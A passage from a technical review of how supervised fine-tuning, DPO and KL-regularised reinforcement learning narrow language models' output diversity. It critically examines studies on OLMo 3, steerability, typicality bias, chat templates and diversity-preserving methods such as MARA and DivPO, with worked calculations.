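This strengthens the case that the objective alone doesn't determine the outcome, because the same loss function reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another. But it also makes the two SFT figures a poor measure of how much each dataset narrows a model. Nobody trained the base model on Instruct's data alone, and doing so might have given a figure higher or lower than 62%.

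The datasets also differ in too many ways to show which feature matters. Instruct's has more sources, examples of function calls and no reasoning, and any of these could have made its answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in diversity to the number of teachers and say that Think's SFT model was less varied on every task. Their scores show two exceptions, IFEval (instructions with rules that a program can check) and WildBench (difficult requests from real users).

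The DPO stage has the same problem. DPO removed about 11% of the diversity that Think still had and 37% of what Instruct had. The researchers suggest that Think may have had little diversity left to lose, but the two models' preference pairs also differed.

A cleaner experiment would train copies of the base model on the same prompts and vary only the number of teacher models that wrote the answers. The researchers list direct tests of the data as future work. Their advice to draw on several teachers is a reasonable guess until someone runs such a test.

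RL-Zero's 93% is also weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity than it looks, because the training seems to have changed the model little, and small changes usually leave diversity intact. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero versions answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

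### Turning off the reasoning

The researchers tested whether Think gives similar answers because its written reasoning leads it to one answer before it replies. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go, which made the model answer at once. They conclude that this did not restore diversity on any task and that training had built the loss of diversity into the model's weights.

For mathematics the result is clear. Semantic diversity on GSM8K was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy fell by 18 points. But the results for summaries contradict the general claim:

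| Summaries | Diversity: base model | Diversity: Think | Diversity: Think without reasoning | Win rate: Think | Win rate: Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum news | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Diversity roughly doubled on all three datasets. Some of the increase probably came from bad summaries, because win rates against the reference summaries fell sharply. Even so, answer format seems to affect how varied the summaries are, and it could explain part of the difference between Think and Instruct on this task.

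### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because training that removes a model's different mistakes also makes its answers more alike. To separate this effect from a loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers to each problem and once over only the correct ones.

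The share of the drop that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $D_a$ is the diversity of all answers and $D_c$ the diversity of correct ones. On GSM8K, for example, Instruct lost 0.094 over all answers and 0.061 over correct ones, so the share is 65%. Applying the formula to the final Instruct model's scores gives:

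| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Share of the drop among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
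| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the drop therefore remains when only correct answers count. The researchers report shares broadly similar to those calculated from their scores for IFEval (83%), mathematics (57% to 64%) and HumanEval (less than 10%). For MBPP they report 38%, but their scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so narrowing among correct programs may be more common than they say.

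The HumanEval result is the least reliable. The base model found a correct program within 16 attempts for only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%). A diversity score requires at least two correct programs, so the base model's score of 0.123 comes from at most 23 problems, while Instruct's comes from nearly all 164. The problems the base model can solve are probably the easy ones, which may have fewer different solutions. A fairer comparison would include only problems that both models solved at least twice.

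The researchers also compared the structure of correct programs. They broke each program into small pieces of syntax and measured how many pieces two programs share; the distance between two programs is larger when they share fewer. On MBPP, the average distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

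A high overall diversity score can also hide narrowing among correct answers. One version of RL-Zero trained with rewards for code, from the later OLMo 3.1 release, solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its diversity over all answers was 0.439, slightly higher than the base model's, but its diversity among correct programs was only 0.071.

### Majority voting

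Sampling many answers and taking the most common one is a cheap way to improve accuracy, and it depends on the model's answers not all being the same. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers gave:

| Model | One answer | Most common of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.0% | 80.4% | 24.4 points |
| Think | 93.0% | 93.4% | 0.4 points |

Two models with the same accuracy on one attempt can benefit differently from voting. Suppose both are right 56% of the time. One has a 56% chance on every problem and spreads its mistakes over many wrong answers, so the correct answer nearly always wins the vote. The other is always right on 56% of problems and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the rest, so voting changes nothing.

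But low diversity explains only part of Think's small gain. Each model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so Think could have gained about 4 points at most. Think was also more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

Think without reasoning and the mathematics version of RL-Zero make a better comparison because both got about 49% of algebra problems right on one attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity among correct answers determines the gain. But different correct solutions to an equation all count as votes for the same answer, so their variety can't help directly. A model that varies its correct solutions probably also varies its wrong answers, which does help.

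Think can still benefit from voting when it is less confident in its answer. On CRUXEval, where models predict the output of a piece of code, voting raised its accuracy from 15.8% to 29.4%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting slightly reduced every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Counting only outputs of adequate quality

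In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that diversity has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different outputs that meet a quality standard, divided by the number sampled.

For example, suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which 4 run, and all 4 do different things. It scores 4/16, or 0.25. A preference-tuned model also writes 16 programs, of which 14 run, but these do only 7 different things, so it scores 7/16, or 0.44. More of the tuned model's working programs are duplicates, but someone who wants a range of programs gets 7 from it instead of 4.

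The researchers tested this on 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Each programming task described the input to a function but left its purpose open, so there was no single correct program. One task, for instance, supplied lists of four numbers and asked for any function that processed them. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs were the same if they returned identical results throughout. For stories, GPT-4.1-mini rated both quality and similarity, and the distance between stories $g$ and $g'$ was

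$$d(g,g') = V(g)\, V(g')\, \big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

where $V$ is quality and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is similarity, both between 0 and 1.

One study compared released models at four stages (base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) in two generations of Llama, at about 8 and 70 billion parameters. Measures that ignore quality often showed less diversity after preference tuning, particularly with reinforcement learning. But the preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than both the base and SFT models, for programs and for stories.

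Karouzos and colleagues cite this as evidence that preference-tuned models are more diverse among high-quality outputs. Shypula and colleagues found instead that preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied in what they did, but the models produced so many more valid programs that the total number of different usable programs rose. Both studies found less variety among good outputs, so their findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ in whether having more good outputs makes up for the lost variety.

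Where the models appear to lose diversity depends partly on the measure. The formula for stories gives two excellent but similar stories (quality 0.9, similarity 0.6) a distance of 0.32, and two mediocre but very different ones (quality 0.5, similarity 0.2) a distance of 0.20. A model can therefore score as more diverse only because its stories are better, and a reader who wants different plots might not notice more variety.

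For programs, the researchers also use a version that averages over pairs and counts a valid program and an invalid one as completely different. Sixteen copies of one valid program score 0, but eight copies of it and eight invalid programs score 0.53. Invalid programs can therefore raise this score, although a model that writes almost only invalid programs will still score low.

The comparison between stages isn't perfectly controlled either. For Llama 2, the SFT and DPO models come from the Allen Institute's Tülu project, while the reinforcement learning models are Meta's own, so they differ in training data as well as objectives.

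### Tasks on which sameness does harm

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent* that no single standard of diversity suits every task. Karouzos and colleagues cite them for the resulting practical problem that current methods cannot selectively preserve diversity on the tasks where it is useful.

The Olmo results show why this would be worth doing. On CNN/DailyMail, DPO raised Instruct's win rate from 20.0% to 95.4% but cut semantic diversity from 0.223 to 0.075. For someone who needs one good summary, the higher win rate is worth the lost diversity. For stories, Think and Instruct beat the base model in 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, which is a real drawback for a writer looking for ideas.

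Questions about values are harder to judge. Semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested subjects, fell by 78% for both models. Sixteen similar answers could each set out several views fairly, or they could all defend the same one, and average similarity doesn't distinguish the two. The logical measure gives a little more information: Think's score stayed just above 1, so its answers contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. But the researchers acknowledge that contradictions may come from confusion as easily as from a range of opinions.

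### Whether a lost view can still be requested

A model that usually defends one view may still be useful if it can argue for another on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training towards one view also damages this ability. They distinguish default collapse, where the model almost always gives the same view in response to a neutral question, from a loss of steerability, where it becomes less able to take a particular view when instructed to.

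The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual goals against loyalty to a group. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open. They trained a separate copy of the model towards each end of each dimension, making 12 runs, and tested each copy on 1,536 questions kept out of training, including every question about work and family.

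The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows instructions to take either side, and as recognised only if it can identify which answer fits each side.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Recognises both sides | Steerable to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
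| After further training on recognition | 90% | 94% | 95% |

SFT almost eliminated steerability, and the model could no longer tell which answer belonged to the other side. Further SFT on recognition questions restored both abilities and mostly kept the new default. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, partly because the two kinds of prompt are worded almost identically.

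The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. When they were told to take the untrained side, their scores fell from 6.3 to 5.1, on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 means balance. The model could still argue for a view it almost never selected from two options. Much of the collapse to 0.9% may therefore be specific to multiple-choice questions, the only format used in training.

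Preference tuning had similar effects. With RLHF, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.2$ in the notation used here) to 92% with a very weak one ($\beta = 0.001$). When the researchers reversed the labels on a quarter of the training questions, 93% of default answers were still on the trained side under the weak penalty. With 45% reversed, the share was 70%. A modest majority in the preference data can become nearly the only view the model gives. For GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, steerability fell below 25% with the weakest penalty but stayed above 80% with the strongest.

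But models trained with a weaker penalty were not always less steerable. In free text, the RLHF models trained with a very weak penalty ended at 5.4 on the seven-point scale, while some trained with a stronger one ended at about 4.3. The RLHF multiple-choice scores should be interpreted cautiously, because most of the trained models gave the two answer letters less than 40% of the next-token probability.

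An extra experiment with Pew survey questions produced a smaller loss. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority opinion of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two abilities don't always decline together.

All of these runs trained a model on a single set of opposing values, so their training data was far more one-sided than OLMo 3's. They show that training can remove access to a view as well as make it less common, but they don't show how often this happens in released models. Giving the same steering instructions to each OLMo 3 checkpoint would test this directly.

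## Why preference objectives narrow a model's outputs

The OLMo 3 checkpoints show at which stages answers become more alike, but not why. When the SFT data come from a single teacher, the student copies the teacher's narrow range. But preference tuning can narrow even a model that was still varied after SFT, as DPO did with Llama after SFT on Reddit summaries. This is partly because the policy that maximises the preference objective can be far less varied than the reference policy.

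### How reward differences become odds

As the first section showed, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The prompt stays the same, so the formulas here leave it out.) The rescaling is the same for every answer, so it cancels from the odds between any two:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

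Suppose a reference policy writes one good summary of an article 80% of the time and a different good summary 20% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. The table gives the probability of the more common summary after perfect optimisation.

| Rewards | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 80% |
| Common summary 0.1 higher | 91.6% | 99.999% |
| Rare summary 0.1 higher | 59.5% | 0.02% |

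When one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, tuning multiplies the odds of the model writing it rather than the other by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the model almost always writes the higher-scoring summary, whichever one was more common before tuning. Yet a difference of 0.1 could easily be an error in the reward model.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by ten. Two teams that both set $\beta$ to 0.1 may therefore be training their models to favour high-reward outputs to very different degrees.

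DPO aims at the same optimum, with rewards implied by the recorded comparisons. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the penalty doesn't limit the gap for that pair. This happens whenever a pair is judged only once, which is common.

### An optimum with little variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) bases its argument on this ratio. The paper argues that, under common settings, a model would concentrate on one kind of answer even if training solved the problem perfectly, with unlimited computing power and good data, so researchers shouldn't treat collapse as a fault of PPO or GRPO.

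When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the trained policy puts nearly all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. The paper gives 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$, at which a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's odds over another by more than $10^{43}$. The paper also tests the formula on a small simulated problem with two good regions, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with 0.75, where the reference policy favours the lower-reward region. The formula predicts that the trained policy switches to favouring the higher-reward region as $\beta$ falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

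In mathematics, every correct answer normally earns a reward of 1. When two answers earn equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$. A rare correct method therefore stays rare relative to a common one, even with a weaker penalty.

"Collapse" is too strong a word for this second case. In the example, the ratio stays 4 to 1, so the optimum is as varied among good answers as the reference policy was. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Their argument explains why training with equal rewards doesn't add variety, but it can't explain why a tuned model has less variety than its reference.

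Researchers showed this narrowing by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds, but the runs that settled on 2 went against them.

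A likely reason is that the objective barely penalises a model for always giving the common answer. With equal rewards, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that answer and $\beta = 0.01$, such a model scores only 0.002 below the optimum. If a batch happens to contain the common answer too often and training reinforces it, the penalty is too weak to reverse the shift.

### The proposed correction

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. Every good answer then receives the reward

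$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example with two summaries, suppose both earn 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The common summary is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare one now earns $1 + 0.1 \log 4$, or 1.139. This lead multiplies its odds by exactly 4, so the optimum gives both summaries the same probability.

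In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat, a dataset of real users' chatbot conversations, and tested it on a separate set of creative prompts. A reward model not used in training scored the answers. RLOO in the table is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt.

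| Training | Reward from the second model | Wording (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, KL penalty reversed | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but not semantic diversity, the measure that fell most in the pseudo-labelling experiment. This may be because its formula evens out the probabilities of individual texts, and many high-scoring texts can be paraphrases of one idea. Similarly, in tests on models that design drug molecules, MARA found about 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but measures of larger structural differences mostly didn't improve, and one count fell from 67 to 59.

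The correction also depends heavily on the reward model. An answer's bonus grows as its reference probability shrinks, so a bizarre answer that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold gets one of the largest bonuses. One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep a model from producing such text, and MARA cancels that penalty among answers above the threshold.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

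*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), however, argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, because it reweights those probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is never zero. The paper concludes that a model trained this way cannot collapse to a deterministic policy or one that uses only a few answers.

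The proof is correct and compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, because a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter. In the earlier table, when the common summary scores 0.1 higher and $\beta$ is 0.01, the rare one has a probability of about 1 in 88,000. A user who asks for sixteen summaries would see it in roughly one batch out of 5,500, so the model has collapsed by any of the diversity measures used in this field.

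The formula also shows how much protection the penalty gives. If the best possible answer scores $\Delta$ more than answer $y$, then

$$\pi^*(y) \ge \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, every such answer keeps at least 90% of its reference probability at $\beta = 1$, at least 37% at $\beta = 0.1$, and possibly as little as 0.005% at $\beta = 0.01$. Whether a penalty prevents collapse in practice therefore depends on $\beta$ and the spread of rewards.

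*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the penalty must be tuned carefully. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation, credits the penalty with reducing mode collapse but uses a light one, setting $\beta$ to 0.01 for new images and 0.02 for edits. At 0.01, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an image's odds by $e^{100}$ at the optimum, so the penalty would protect variety mainly among images with almost equal rewards.

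Real training doesn't always follow the formula. Kirk and colleagues found less per-input diversity with a stronger penalty, whereas there should be more at the optimum. Predictions based on the optimum are reliable only if training gets close to it.

### Raters who favour familiar text

When two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, but people may not give equally good answers equal rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The hypothesis draws on findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be more truthful when they are easy to process.

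They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, since the model learned from a vast amount of writing. The reward then has a part for true quality and a part for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

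$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the exponent above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. Two equally good summaries with reference odds of 4 to 1 then end up with odds of 16 to 1, and the rare one's share falls from 20% to 6%. Lowering $\beta$ makes this worse because it gives the same bias more weight.

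MARA's correction has the same form with the opposite sign. For good answers, it adds a reward of $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which reduces the exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to 0 and makes all of them equally likely.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ using GLM 4.5, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

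It is less certain that familiarity causes the higher ratings. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clear prose. If so, raters who rewarded only clarity could still produce a positive $\alpha$. Matching the pairs on clarity as well as correctness would be a stricter test.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 into the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a ratio of 4 to 1 into about 11,000 to 1. But if raters respond to typicality per token, the correct value for a 100-token answer is 0.0057. The exponent is then 1.057, and 4 to 1 becomes 4.3 to 1. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect, but these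 figures alone don't show that it is large enough to cause collapse.

Raters' bias toward familiar answers should matter most when many answers are equally good. When asked directly to name a US state, a model in Zhang and colleagues' paper answered California 95% of the time and Texas in nearly all the other cases. Raters have no reason to think California is a better answer than Ohio, so a slight preference for the familiar could lead the model to favour California, although other causes could produce the same pattern. The model could still produce other states when asked for several answers with their probabilities.

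### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The argument so far assumes that a model can reach the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines what happens if it can't, using rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one.

With no KL penalty, any policy that gives only valid answers gets a perfect score, whether it gives one answer or thousands. Adding a penalty and shrinking $\beta$ towards zero singles out one of these policies, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This model removes the base model's invalid answers and keeps the odds between valid ones unchanged, which is close to ideal for variety.

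But a language model writes one token at a time, and it may be unable to match the filtered model. To do so, it needs the right probabilities at every point where valid answers branch, which is much harder than memorising one valid answer. As $\beta$ shrinks, a small advantage in validity outweighs any difference in variety, so Dymetman expects training to favour policies that concentrate on a few answers. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

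His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model conditions on all the earlier tokens, and about 35% of its output is valid. The trained model conditions only on the previous token, so it can't use the first token when generating the last. Training started as close to the base model as this restriction allows.

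| $\beta$ | Probability of the top sequence (0, 0, 0) | Effective number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The effective number is the exponential of the entropy that Dymetman reports, and it is about 7.4 for the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, copying the previous token each time let the trained model get round its restriction, and 97% of its outputs were (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) or (2, 2, 2). At lower values of $\beta$, almost all of its outputs were (0, 0, 0).

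Restricting the model to the previous token explains only part of the fall from about seven sequences to one. If all its output must be valid, such a model can produce at most three different sequences, because the middle token has to determine both ends. That explains the fall to three. But a model that produces all three by copying the previous token is just as valid as one that always writes (0, 0, 0), and it can be closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the objective at every $\beta$. The fall from three sequences to one must therefore come from training getting stuck.

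When Dymetman removed the restriction, training from the base model still collapsed at low $\beta$, although it could now have produced the filtered model. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. Lowering $\beta$ in stages may therefore preserve more variety than starting with a low value.

This distinction also helps with a dispute about KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence between the model and its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model reaches the target with either direction, so the direction matters much less than the target.

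If the model is restricted, the direction does matter. Suppose the target gives 49.5% probability to each of two good answers, A and B, and 0.5% to each of two bad answers, C and D. Suppose also that the model can only write A every time or choose evenly among all four.

| Model's policy | $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$ | $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$ |
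|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.70 | infinite |
| A, B, C and D equally | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Standard KL-regularised training minimises the divergence in the first column, so it would choose A every time. Minimising the second would keep B, but half of the outputs would then be bad. Dymetman's experiment has the same trade-off. The restricted model that was closest to the filtered model by the second measure produced only 39% valid output, barely above the base model's 35%.

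His formulas also show why the same $\beta$ can have very different effects in two settings. With binary rewards, perfect training multiplies the odds of a valid answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.455$ the factor is 9, which raises the share of valid answers from 50% to 90% for one model, but only from 10% to 50% for a weaker one. The weaker model needs $\beta = 0.23$ to reach 90%.

### Chat templates

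Prompt formatting can also narrow a model's answers, even when its weights stay the same. Developers usually train chat models with a template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared answers to prompts in this layout with answers to the bare instruction. They used five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks, and sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

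In one test, a model asked for random news wrote 1,024 headlines. Their topics included sport, health and politics when the prompt was the bare instruction, but nearly all were about science when the template was used.

The next table shows semantic diversity for two of the tasks. In ROCStory, the model completes a short story, and in ELI5, it answers questions that call for a simple explanation.

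| Model | Stories: template | Stories: bare | Explanations: template | Explanations: bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The Tulu model was trained with SFT but not preference tuning, so SFT alone can produce the effect.

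Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased diversity only a little. Using the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped more, but the bare instruction still gave the most variety. Models seem to respond to anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant. The template also made token choices more predictable, which suggests that the model commits early to one kind of answer.

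Some of the extra variety may be of little use. Without the template, a chat model might continue the instruction instead of following it, which would raise measured semantic diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off the OLMo Think model's reasoning, its summaries became more varied but much worse. Yun and colleagues found that using a different format from the one in training lowers scores on mathematics and on instructions with strict rules. A quality check on the same stories and explanations would show how much of the extra variety is useful.

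### Narrowing that spreads between questions

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied on questions it can solve, its answers also become less varied on questions it cannot yet solve. The paper calls this the transfer of diversity degradation.

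Rewards on the unsolved questions can't directly cause this narrowing, because GRPO has no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Any KL penalty would pull the model back towards its reference. The narrowing must therefore come from parameter changes made while training on other questions.

Lost variety is especially harmful on unsolved questions, because the model needs different attempts to find a solution. If each of sixteen independent attempts has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 56%, but it stays at 5% if all sixteen are copies of a single attempt. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning improved accuracy on one attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, sometimes to below the base model's level.

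The evidence for this spread comes from questions whose answers can be checked by a program and fall into a manageable number of outcomes, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. Summaries and advice have no such list of outcomes, so the effect might be stronger or weaker there.

### Which causes could act under domain shift

When a model trains on Reddit posts and then summarises news, reward differences can narrow its news summaries only through the parameters used for both domains. The other causes can affect the target domain by different means, but none of the experiments on them varied the domain in a controlled way.

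| Cause | How it could reach the target domain | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Small $\beta$ with unequal rewards | Through shared parameters | GX-Chen and colleagues trained on one set of chat prompts and tested on another |
| Typicality bias | The model learns a general taste for familiar text | HelpSteer ratings, with no separate target domain |
| A model that can't represent the optimum | Through shared parameters, after collapse on the source | Dymetman's 27 sequences, with no prompts |
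| Chat template | The same template surrounds prompts from both domains | Nine tasks, with no defined source domain |
| Spread between questions | Directly | Solved and unsolved reasoning questions |

GX-Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing diversity loss on new prompts with the loss on training prompts. Semantic diversity on their new prompts fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 with GRPO and RLOO. But both sets of prompts contained chat requests, and the results table has no diversity scores for the training prompts, so the two losses can't be compared.

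The Sheffield results are better evidence that narrowing carries over to a new domain, although the team didn't test what causes it. DPO on Reddit comparisons nearly halved the variety of Llama's news summaries when SFT had used Reddit data, but didn't change it when SFT had used news. Narrowing on the source therefore doesn't always spread to the target, and none of the five causes explains why SFT on news prevented this.

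Typicality bias would be the easiest of these causes to test across domains, because OpenAI's comparisons cover Reddit and news summaries. Fitting $\alpha$ separately to each set, with pairs matched on accuracy, would show whether people favour familiar text equally in both. To test the role of $\beta$, a team could tune several models on Reddit comparisons with different penalty strengths and measure the diversity of their outputs on Reddit and news. If diversity falls in both domains as the penalty weakens, the objective is probably responsible for part of the loss in each.

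## Training methods designed to keep outputs varied

Researchers have tried to keep the outputs of preference-tuned models varied by changing the training pairs, the reward, the training objective or the prompt. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods applied before training, when developers generate or select candidate answers. Other methods change what training rewards. Most were developed for chat and creative writing, so their value to a team moving from Reddit posts to news depends on whether the added variety carries over to new kinds of prompt.

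### Preferring rare good answers

When developers build DPO pairs from a model's own answers, they usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
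2. Put answers near the top of the reward range in one set and answers near the bottom in another. A setting $\rho$ fixes how much of the range each set covers.
3. Take the rarest answer in the top set as the winner and the most common answer in the bottom set as the loser.
4. Train on the pair with the DPO loss.

Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words or the verdict of another language model. Suppose a model writes six summaries of an article:

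| Summary | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 |
| B | 9 | −31 |
| C | 8.5 | −24 |
| D | 5 | −40 |
| E | 1.5 | −22 |
| F | 0 | −35 |

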